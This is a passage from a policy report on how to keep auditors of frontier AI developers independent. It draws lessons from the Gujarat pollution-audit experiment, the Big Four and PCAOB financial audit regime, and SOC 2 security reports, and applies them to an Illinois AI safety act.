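The same audit firms seem to have reported more honestly when the terms of their work changed, so the result doesn't seem to be explained by better auditors joining the reformed group. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants in the reformed group than at plants under the old rules. When the researchers instead compared each reading with its back-check, the estimate for these firms was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

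An independent survey about six months after the last audits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the researchers detected no clear change in air pollution. The average also depended partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

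The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, apparently because they had the most to fear from honest reports. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were threats to close the plant or orders to cut off its power. For plants less than 50% over the limit, under 10% of responses were that severe.

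The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They warned that these figures depended on strong assumptions and left out some costs of cutting pollution.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Reported pollution in that group jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus may have mattered, although the researchers hadn't randomized it separately. Higher pay alone probably did little. The researchers estimated that proper measurements cost an auditor about $520 more per plant, while the reform raised average pay by only about $420. Without back-checks, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings.

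### Unconscious bias

Some psychologists suggest that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. Duflo and colleagues cite two articles that make this case: *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), by Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein, and *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore. In laboratory studies of this kind of bias, researchers typically give people the same ambiguous material and vary whose side they are on. People tend to favor their own side, often while believing that they are being fair.

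If this is right, the inequality above is incomplete, because it describes only an auditor who knows that a pass is false and weighs the risk of getting caught. An auditor who sincerely believes a lenient judgment doesn't weigh that risk, so a larger penalty might make them more careful but wouldn't directly deter the error.

The Gujarat results show that auditors who are close to their clients still respond to incentives. But most of the misconduct there was probably conscious, since an auditor who skips a measurement and writes down a number just under the limit does so knowingly.

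Frontier AI audits will involve more judgment. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether giving three extra people access to the model weights for a weekend is a material deviation, which leaves more room for the bias psychologists describe. Laboratory tasks are shorter and simpler than a real audit, where colleagues and lawyers may challenge a lenient reading, so they don't show how large the bias would be. They are still a reason to worry about who chooses the auditor, even when nobody involved is corrupt.

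### Other ways to pay for an AI audit

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to the auditee-pays model, including industry levies, regulator-managed funds, and payment by insurers or by business customers in high-stakes sectors. They don't recommend any yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The table applies the main options to the illustrative client above. Its last column shows how much future profit from audit fees an auditor would risk by reporting a breach.

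| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Profit at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee pays | Developer | Developer | $6.1 million |
| Pooled or government fund, without assignment | Developer | All developers, or taxpayers | $6.1 million |
| Pooled fund with random yearly assignment | Regulator | All developers | None |
| Single five-year term | Developer | Developer | $3.2 million after the first audit, then falling to zero |
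| Insurer pays | Insurer | Developer, through its premium | Depends on what the insurer wants |
| Philanthropy | Donors or the auditor | Donors | None, but future access may be at risk |

Paying auditors from a pooled fund doesn't remove their reason to please the developer if the developer still chooses who gets paid. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about Gujarat, where plants could have kept shopping for lenient auditors if the researchers had changed only the source of the money.

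Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that governments either fund independent evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them, so that no evaluator would depend financially on any one developer. Its policy framework, written mainly for the federal government, also mentions a common industry fund. To discourage companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially in high-stakes cases.

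This would be fairly close to the Gujarat reform, but most of it is optional. The framework would require developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. It recommends steps to build the wider system, which could include pooled funding, and random assignment "could" follow. A legislature could adopt the requirement and still let developers choose and pay their own evaluators. One enforcement option would partly address this by letting an agency act when an evaluator was unqualified, not sufficiently disinterested, or short of time or access.

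The proposed ratings also differ from back-checks, in which someone repeats part of the evaluator's work. Anthropic suggests judging evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, but a well-argued report can still rest on a false reading of the company's logs, and only a back-check would reveal that.

Anthropic doesn't estimate what a fund would cost. With five developers and the example's $5 million audits, the fund would need $25 million a year, plus administration. Repeating one audit in five at full cost would add $5 million. If the developers split the $30 million equally, each would pay $6 million, which is 1.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, so a levy in proportion to revenue would be easier on the smaller companies. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for a substantial expansion of AI auditing. The main objection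 to an industry fund is that the audited companies may collectively control it. If their representatives set its budget or rules, the fund could favor lenient auditors just as a single client might.

Government funding avoids this, but it makes auditors dependent on politicians, who can cut budgets or put pressure on a case. Taxpayers would also pay for checks on some very wealthy companies. For a rough sense of scale, Brundage and colleagues put the annual funding of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, at £66 million. Anthropic suggests that government evaluators could eventually supplement or even replace private ones.

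If a regulator assigns the auditor, the developer loses its main source of leverage, whoever pays. The main drawback is that auditors lose their knowledge of a developer when they are reassigned. If an auditor's first audit of a developer cost 25% more than a $5 million repeat audit, giving all five developers in the example a new auditor every year would add $6.25 million a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. A three-year or five-year assignment would keep most of the benefit of regulator assignment as long as the developer couldn't dismiss the auditor early. The regulator would also need to know which auditors are competent, and the developer would find it harder to correct a poor choice.

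A fixed term is a weaker measure because it can leave the choice of auditor with the developer. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) argue that a mandatory limit would shift bargaining power toward auditors, who would no longer worry about losing the client over a dispute. They also expect auditors to stop low-balling and charge more. But if the developer can end the contract early, the auditor could still lose the remaining years. In the example, four remaining years are worth about $3.2 million, so deterring a false pass would still require a loss of about $63 million. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when the researchers found widespread false reporting.

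The usual objection to fixed terms is that they force out an auditor just when it understands the client well. One compromise is retendering, in which the company must put the contract out to bid but its current auditor can compete. *Audit Retendering and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019) models this as an auction and concludes that retendering always leaves investors better informed than compulsory rotation, because they can learn something from whether the company chooses to keep its auditor. The model also predicts that the company will pay extra to keep an auditor that knows more about the company than other bidders do.

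The American Accounting Association describes research in its journal *The Accounting Review* which found that competition among auditors for clients encourages companies to shop for favorable opinions on their internal controls. More bidding therefore carries this risk in Illinois, where audits must assess those controls.

Insurers could pay for audits and include the cost in their premiums. Brundage and colleagues find this promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, and so should want an accurate report. The main objection is that an insurer cares only about the losses it would have to cover. A policy with a $100 million limit would cover less than a tenth of any property loss that the Illinois act counts as catastrophic. The insurer might also exclude AI risks altogether, or accept a superficial audit to win a profitable customer. Requiring high coverage limits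 would help, if insurers were willing to offer them.

Philanthropy already pays for some of this work. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that works on audit methods and plans pilot audits. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of its funding. Its funders include foundations, an AI insurance company, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered it free use of their models.

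Donors would have to give about $25 million a year to cover the five audits in the example, and they could lose interest or favor particular conclusions. Companies with over $500 million in revenue would get their audits for free. Evaluators would also still depend on developers for access to future models, and for those whose work requires it, losing access could be worse than losing a fee.

Cooling-off periods restrict job moves between AI companies and auditors, which none of these payment models affect. Anthropic suggests them as a possible safeguard, and Brundage and colleagues want them for moves in both directions. A one-year ban could cost an expert a year's pay at a frontier company. The main objection when experts are scarce is that audit firms would have to offer more to recruit them, and some experts would still refuse to become auditors. A narrower ban, covering only senior members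 of the audit team and only the company they audited, would deter fewer recruits.

### From factories to AI companies

The Gujarat experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked. Formal safeguards had failed there for years, and many of the same audit firms became more honest when their incentives changed. This should worry lawmakers in Illinois, whose act has fewer safeguards than Gujarat's old system and lets the developer choose its auditor. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in frontier AI, for several reasons.

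Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because there were many auditors. The sample included 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more firms wanted to join the reformed group than the researchers needed. For frontier AI, a regulator might have only four or five qualified firms. If one had sold consulting services to a developer, another employed several of the developer's former staff and a third had helped write the developer's framework, the regulator might have only one firm left to assign to that developer.

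The accuracy bonus would be hard to copy for the same reason. The researchers could rank auditors because each had reported many pollution readings, which a second team could repeat with the same equipment. A frontier auditor might produce one or two reports a year, each on a different company, so a bonus for the most accurate half would depend heavily on which developers each auditor was examining.

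Parts of an AI audit would still allow back-checks. A second team could recount the people with access to the weights or examine a fresh sample of logs. It couldn't as easily show that the first auditor was wrong to call a deviation immaterial. Illinois would also have to change its law to allow back-checks, because the act gives access only to the auditor the developer hires and lets the developer stop that auditor from keeping copies.

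Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation may matter more in markets with few auditors, which would give auditors a stronger reason to do good work. Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?* describes a study that found weak competition among large accounting firms wasn't a problem. But Duflo and colleagues add that recent American history suggests concentration isn't enough to keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

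The drop in pollution may be harder to reproduce in AI audits than the increase in honest reporting. Gujarat's regulator received the auditors' reports and could shut a plant down. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their power or water cut off at least once. Illinois officials will receive redacted reports and can seek at most $3 million per violation, so honest audits might change developers' behavior less, unless customers and investors react to them.

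Besides the audit fee, frontier AI clients can also offer auditors well-paid jobs, consulting contracts, free computing and early access to models. A reform that changed only who pays the fee would leave these incentives in place. Lawmakers would therefore need to have an outside party assign auditors, limit other business between auditor and client, and give someone the power to repeat part of the audit.

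In Gujarat, plants paid much less for an audit than an honest audit cost, which was a sign that auditors were skipping measurements. Regulators could check for this fairly easily in frontier audits by comparing fees with the likely cost of the work, but the Illinois act doesn't require the audit report to disclose the fee.

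## The financial audit market

Listed companies in the United States must disclose what they pay their auditors, and federal law has required audits of their accounts since the 1930s. These audits provide a long record of what happens when a law requires companies to have an auditor but lets them choose and pay it. The evidence is observational because, unlike in the Gujarat experiment, auditors were not assigned at random. One audit firm's work may therefore look better than another's simply because it has easier clients.

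### From eight firms to four

Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four, audit nearly all the largest companies. They audit about 90% of "large accelerated filers", a category that starts at roughly $700 million of publicly traded shares, according to Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026), which covers 6,286 companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Other firms audit most smaller companies. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the Big Four audit about 80% of the US stock market by value. American companies paid a record $18.7 billion in audit fees in the 2025 financial year, and according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026), the Big Four received 69% of it, a share that has barely changed in two decades.

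Britain's market is even more concentrated. The Big Four audited 97 of the 100 largest London-listed companies in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Four Firms Dominate UK Audit Market, Smaller Firms Gain Work* (2026). The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, has tried to help smaller firms compete. FRC (2025) reported that these firms did 40% of audits of "public interest entities", such as listed companies, banks and insurers, in 2024, up from 22% at the start of the decade. But the Big Four still collected 91% of the fees for those audits, according to AB magazine's *Fingers in pies*. All 29 companies in the FTSE 350 index that changed auditors in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another.

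The financial audit market had eight large firms for most of the 1980s. Two mergers in 1989 created Ernst & Young and Deloitte & Touche, and a third in 1998 created PricewaterhouseCoopers, leaving five. The firms merged to follow their clients abroad and spread the cost of technology and training. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 reduced the number to four.

Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that hid debts in off-the-books partnerships and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. As investigators began looking into Enron, Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

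Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so it would not have breached a rule capping any one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. DeAngelo's theory also predicts that a firm with so many other clients would have too much to lose by compromising an audit for one of them. Andersen did collapse, but the people handling Enron worked in Houston, where it was one of the biggest clients, and their careers depended on it much more than the firm did. A large accounting firm's team at a frontier developer could be in a similar position, even if the developer's fee is a tiny share of the firm's revenue.

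### Why the market stays concentrated

A company with subsidiaries in sixty countries needs an auditor with staff in most of them. The auditor also needs specialists, for example in valuing insurance liabilities, and can keep them busy only if it has many clients who need them. Lawsuits over a failed audit can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which might bankrupt a mid-sized firm. Directors also have a personal reason to avoid little-known firms, because they can expect more blame for choosing one if the audit turns out to be bad.

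Conflicts of interest narrow the choice further. Suppose a company wants to replace its auditor, but a second Big Four firm runs its computer systems and a third advises it on a merger. Unless it ends one of those contracts, only one Big Four firm is left to hire. In *Audits of Public Companies* (2008), the US Government Accountability Office reported that more than four in five of the large companies it surveyed thought they had at most three firms to choose from.

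With so few firms, the government can't easily threaten to close one. In 2005 KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters, and prosecutors accepted $456 million and outside monitoring instead of indicting it. Many observers believed prosecutors feared reducing the number of large audit firms from four to three. Regulators of frontier AI audits could face this problem from the start. If there are only five qualified auditors, barring one for careless work might leave some developers without an eligible auditor, and the auditors will know that.

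Studies disagree about how much harm concentration does. In 2008, the Government Accountability Office saw no need for immediate action. *Audit Market Structure and Audit Pricing* (Eshleman and Lawson, 2017) found that American companies paid higher fees where the local audit market was more concentrated. *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2012) found that auditors in concentrated markets tolerated more earnings manipulation. By contrast, the study that Going Concern described found that weak competition did no damage.

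*Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (Francis, Michas and Seavey, 2013) may explain part of the disagreement. It compared 42 countries and found that the Big Four's clients reported better-quality earnings where the four together held more of the market, but lower-quality earnings where one or two of them dominated the others. If the same pattern held for frontier AI, a few strong auditors might be fine as long as no single firm dominated. But these findings are correlations, and they rest on indirect signs of manipulation in published accounts. Researchers would have even less evidence for AI audits, since developers publish nothing as standardized as an earnings figure.

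### The Sarbanes-Oxley remedies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a few weeks after Andersen's conviction. Companies still pay their own auditors under the act, but on different terms.

Under the act, an auditor can't sell certain other services to a company whose accounts it audits, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets and acting as management. It can sell the company tax advice if the company's audit committee approves in advance. The large firms can still sell consulting to companies they don't audit. EY, KPMG and PwC had sold or spun off their consulting arms by the end of 2002, but all three later built new ones.

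The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step down from it after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. Deloitte, for example, has audited Microsoft since 1983. Rotation brings in a partner who is less attached to the client's managers, but the new partner still has to answer to colleagues if the firm loses the client.

Sarbanes-Oxley also took the choice of auditor away from executives. A committee of independent directors must appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. These directors still represent the company, but they didn't prepare the accounts. Illinois has no such rule for frontier audits. Its act requires the developer as a whole to retain an auditor, so the executive who runs the safety framework could also choose who checks it. Requiring independent directors to choose the auditor would cost little and wouldn't need any more auditors,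 although some developers might first have to find directors who understand the subject.

An audit firm also can't continue to audit a company if the company's chief executive or one of its senior finance officers worked on the audit for that firm during the previous year. California legislators removed a comparable one-year restriction from AB 1405 before it passed.

The act's largest change was to end the profession's self-regulation. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and can fine or bar auditors. A levy on public companies and securities brokers funds it, so it doesn't depend on audit firms for money. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least once every three years.

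Because these rules were introduced almost together, it's hard to tell which helped, as with Gujarat's package of reforms. Inspections have at least produced regular public data on auditors' work, which hardly existed before.

### What the inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors review a sample of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky. They report a "Part I.A" deficiency when the auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. A deficiency doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Unlike the engineers who took new readings in Gujarat, an inspector usually can't tell what the missing evidence would have shown.

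The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, from the figures that Ho and Flook collected.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's 2025 result is better than their 2020 result of 12%, a figure that then rose until 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The next two largest firms did much worse. A board of directors could reasonably see this as a reason to stay with the Big Four, which makes it harder for smaller firms to win the clients that would help them improve.

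George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts the latest figures. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that chance alone would produce the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The board had published a staff study explaining the firms' progress a year earlier, but did not do so this time. It dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but between May 21 and July 22 in 2026. Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed.

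He admits that he is speculating about a confidential process. His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspections became gentler, or inspectors changed which audits they chose. EY attributes its better results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. International figures partly support the skeptics. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* describes a survey by an international group of audit regulators in which inspectors' findings rose in 2025, continuing an increase since 2022. But the countries and methods differ, and American firms may really have improved faster.

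If Kramer is right, a published deficiency rate can fall because the inspector has become weaker, so anyone who judges AI auditors by their inspection results would also need to monitor the inspectors.

### The board in late 2026

The PCAOB is less secure than it was two years ago. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC, which appoints the board's members and approves its standards and budget (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*), then replaced all but one of the members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The board's budget fell 9.4% to $362 million in 2026. The board has approved a further cut to $350 million for 2027, which still needs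 the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

PCAOB enforcement slowed after the previous chair left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed cases about audit work that year before the departure and five after it. Over 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties for these cases also came before the chair left. Cases take a long time to prepare, so the slowdown could partly reflect the handover.

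The board remains active in other ways. In November 2026 it carried out the largest mass revocation of registrations in its history, according to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026). It also set up five enforcement units, including one named "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on firms' quality-control systems instead of "a handful of audits in isolation", according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. This could uncover problems affecting hundreds of audits at once, but it could also turn inspections into reviews of written procedures that may not work in practice.

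A 2024 standard would have required the largest audit firms to appoint at least one independent person to review how they judged their own quality controls. The board recently voted to drop this requirement, a decision that bears directly on Illinois. According to Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, Logothetis reasoned that the firm would choose, pay, evaluate and potentially remove the reviewer, who might therefore want to preserve the relationship more than to challenge the firm. Logothetis said a real safeguard would need independent control over the reviewer's appointment and pay.

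That is also a fair description of a frontier developer and its auditor under the Illinois act. Logothetis used the argument to abolish a weak check, though others might have used it to strengthen the check. George Botic, the member who stayed on from the old board, voted for the package but regretted this part. He doubted the cost would be significant for the five firms with more than 500 listed clients.

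### The Big Four as AI auditors

In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed the bill, said he expects the Big Four to be able to do the Illinois act's audits. He added that developers might also use smaller research organizations such as METR and Transluce.

The large firms have much of what the work requires. They know how to sample access logs, test whether an approval step worked all year and keep a client's secrets. Sarbanes-Oxley already requires them to assess large companies' internal controls over financial reporting, and Illinois calls for a similar assessment of controls over safety. The main thing they lack is expertise in frontier models, which they could get by contracting with specialists. Still, their first AI audits are unlikely to be better than their financial audits, which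 they have done for a century. As recently as 2023, inspectors found inadequate evidence behind a quarter of the Big Four audits they examined.

All four also do business with AI developers or the companies that own them:

- Deloitte and Anthropic announced an alliance in October 2025 that would give more than 470,000 Deloitte staff access to Claude. Deloitte also audits Microsoft's accounts.
- PwC became OpenAI's largest business customer and the first reseller of its ChatGPT Enterprise product in 2024.
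- KPMG committed $2 billion to Microsoft's cloud and AI services in 2023, over five years, and expected the partnership to bring in much more than that from clients.
- EY has an alliance with Microsoft, and it signed the audits of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta for 2024. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind.

One of the Big Four accounting firms must also audit SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Renaissance Capital's *How the Big Four Accounting Firms Ranked in the 2Q26 IPO Market* (2026) reports that Big Four clients accounted for 98% of the $104.8 billion that companies raised by going public in the second quarter of 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion of that total, far more than the 2% raised by companies with other auditors.

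The Illinois ban on a "financial interest" probably covers none of these ties. The American accounting profession's code of conduct defines that phrase as owning a company's shares or debt, or having a right to acquire them. Accountants would naturally read the act the same way, which would let PwC resell OpenAI's products and audit its safety framework in the same year. A court might read the phrase more broadly, since a reseller earns more when the product sells well. But a developer could still hire one of these firms and wait to see whether the attorney general objects.

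The rules for financial audits are stricter than those for frontier AI audits. The SEC bars an auditor from having a direct business relationship with a company whose accounts it audits, except by providing professional services or buying as an ordinary customer. An auditor that bought Claude for its own staff would count as an ordinary customer, but one that resold the developer's product or marketed services jointly with the developer generally would not. A firm with that kind of relationship could therefore be barred from auditing a developer's financial statements but still be allowed to audit its safeguards against catastrophic risks.

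A firm that audits the developer's accounts has a different kind of tie to it. The SEC permits the firm to sell the developer some additional assurance work, and the firm would start with useful knowledge of the company. But it would also have more to lose from an unwelcome report. If EY reported that Google had broken its safety framework, it would risk its profits from both Alphabet's financial audit and the safety audit, which raises V in the earlier inequality.

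Copying the SEC's rule into Illinois law would leave some developers with too few auditors to choose from. Deloitte, KPMG and PwC all sell services built on Google's cloud, while EY stays out of such an alliance because it audits Alphabet. A strict ban on business ties could therefore leave EY as the only Big Four firm Google could hire. Lawmakers could instead bar resale and joint marketing agreements, allow ordinary purchases, and require the audit report to disclose how much business the firm does with the developer. Some firms would then have to choose between selling a developer's products and auditing it. Some might choose the products, since a large consulting practice may well be worth more than an audit that costs a few million dollars.

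Even ordinary purchases of AI models make an audit firm somewhat dependent on the developer. Deloitte told Ho and Flook that its audit approach is "human-led, AI-powered". If a firm relies on a developer's model, a damaging finding about that developer may lead clients to ask about every audit in which the firm used the model.

### A board for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They hope it would adapt as fast as the private sector.

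Such a body would fill a real gap, since nobody in Illinois has the job of checking the auditors' work. It could also give auditors a reason to be thorough, which neither random assignment nor a guaranteed fee provides. But the PCAOB works on a scale that frontier AI can't match. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each Big Four firm in 2025, enough to make a change in the rate meaningful. Suppose an AI board inspected five audits a year, and each had a 20% chance of being deficient. The chance that it would find no deficient audits, even if its inspectors missed nothing, is

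0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

If the auditors improved until the chance was 8%, the probability of a clean year would be about 66%. The board would need many years of results to tell those two situations apart, and published rates would be nearly useless for comparing auditors. But with only five audits a year, the board could examine each one in depth, repeating some tests and publishing detailed criticisms.

Funding is a similar problem. The PCAOB's 2027 budget equals about 1.9% of what American companies paid for audits in 2025. The same share of the five $5 million audits in the earlier example would be less than $500,000 a year, perhaps enough for one or two frontier AI experts at industry salaries. A useful board would need a levy that takes a much larger share of audit fees, though it would still be small relative to the developers' revenue. The board would also compete for staff with the auditors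 it inspects. The PCAOB draws many of its people from audit firms, and Kramer asks whether its chairman stepped aside from decisions about EY. Frontier AI has far fewer experts, so almost every qualified inspector might have worked for a developer or one of its auditors.

Government approval of the body's standards would give them legal weight, but it would also give politicians influence. The SEC cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced its members even though the PCAOB was a private corporation with a dedicated levy. The Supreme Court had removed one protection in 2010, when it struck down limits on the SEC's power to dismiss board members. A state designing its own board could set the levy in law and appoint members for fixed terms. The legislature could later repeal these protections, but it would have to do so openly.

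Illinois would first have to change its access rules, as it would for back-checks. The board could inspect the auditor's evidence on the developer's premises if the law gave it a right to enter and required the developer to preserve what the auditor had seen.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that, until a legislature sets up such a body, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of auditors and their work. This would not require a new law, but the assessors would depend on developers and auditors to show them the files.

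## SOC 2 security reports

Accountants also issue SOC 2 reports, which are signed opinions on the controls that a service company, such as a cloud provider, uses to protect the systems and data its customers rely on. These controls resemble a frontier developer's safeguards much more closely than financial accounts do.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports in 2011. They are now among the most popular examinations of their type, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's own Journal of Accountancy. Companies usually buy a SOC 2 report because a business customer wants to see one before signing a contract.

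### What the accountant checks

The accountant measures the company against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. The criteria are general. They include restricting access to sensitive information, for example, but the company decides how. The accountant judges whether the company's controls are good enough to meet the criteria, given what the company has promised its customers.

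A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. In the earlier example, a developer requires a second person to approve each access to its model weights. For a Type 1 report dated June 30, the accountant would check that the approval step existed that day and made sense, even if the company had introduced it only a week before. For a Type 2 report covering the whole year, the accountant would also check whether people had followed it throughout the year.

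A Type 2 engagement goes roughly as follows:

1. The company chooses which of the five categories to cover and draws the boundary of the system.
2. Management describes the system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria.
3. The accountant tests each control by interviewing staff, inspecting settings and documents, and checking a sample of records.
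4. The accountant lists every test and its result, including exceptions, which are cases where a control failed.
5. The accountant decides whether the exceptions are serious enough to qualify the opinion, then signs it.

An accountant who checks only a small sample may miss failures. Suppose 5% of the year's accesses to the weights lacked a second approval. An accountant who checked 25 at random would have about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of finding nothing wrong. With a sample of 60, the chance would fall below 5%. Larger samples take more hours, so a firm that has agreed to a very low price has a reason to keep its samples small.

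In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki stresses that a SOC 2 report offers the same level of assurance as a financial audit but isn't a certification. Accountants can examine very different things for two companies' SOC 2 reports, so a reader has to check each report to see what it covers and whether a clean opinion came with a list of exceptions.

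### How a clean report can miss the riskiest system

Suppose a developer sells a chat service to businesses and trains its next model on a separate research cluster. It chooses the security category and defines the system as the chat service, including its servers, its customer database and the staff who run it. The accountant tests 80 controls over twelve months, finds no exceptions and signs a clean opinion. That opinion doesn't cover the research cluster, where 600 people can copy the unreleased model's weights without being logged.

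Everything in that report is true, and the boundary isn't necessarily dishonest, since the customers want to know about their own data, which is in the chat service. A customer who read the system description carefully might notice that it left out the research cluster, but someone who saw only a SOC 2 badge on the developer's website would have no way to know.

The company can also leave out the controls run by a supplier, such as the cloud provider that hosts its servers. The reader then needs the supplier's SOC 2 report, which has its own boundary.

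### Cheap reports and compliance software

Four firms dominate the audits of large listed companies, but many small accounting firms sign SOC 2 reports. Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for them. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts the annual revenue of one vendor, Vanta, at about $300 million. The software can improve the process by collecting evidence directly from a company's systems, so the client doesn't have to send the accountant dozens of screenshots.

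Most vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign the reports, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small and sometimes with overseas operations, that sign for the vendors' customers. Some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours. Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance firm Schellman, told the Journal of Accountancy that you can compare any five reports from such providers and "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Other accountants described intense pressure on fees, and according to the article, rushed examiners may take the client's word when they should run a test.

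These critics have a commercial interest, because cheap providers compete with their firms. Vendors reply that they have made SOC 2 more efficient and accessible. Both accounts may be right. A company that needs a report only to satisfy a contract has little reason to pay for a thorough one, and the customer who relies on the report doesn't choose the accountant.

The vendors also create a new way for auditors to be captured. In the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, AICPA staff warn accountants about vendors that set the audit fee as part of a package, impose deadlines, sit in on discussions with the client, charge for access to evidence or advertise a "100% pass rate". An accountant who gets most of its work through one vendor may care more about pleasing the vendor than about pleasing any single client. If it makes $1,000 on each report and the vendor sends it 300 clients a year,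 an honest finding that upsets the vendor puts $300,000 a year at risk, compared with $1,000 for one that upsets only a single client.

A limit on how much income an auditor can get from one client wouldn't prevent this, because each client is tiny. Illinois's ban on financial interests wouldn't obviously prevent it either, because the ban covers only the auditor and the developer. Frontier developers are few and large enough to hire auditors directly, so they may never need such an intermediary. California's AB 1405 seems more vulnerable to this problem because it covers audits of many AI systems besides frontier ones, and many small companies could want a cheap report.

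### What peer reviewers find

Accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports must have another accountant review their work every three years. AICPA rules require the reviewer to include SOC 1 or SOC 2 work if the firm does any. (SOC 1 reports cover controls that affect customers' financial statements.) A reviewer calls an engagement "nonconforming" if the firm materially departed from professional standards in doing the work or reporting on it.

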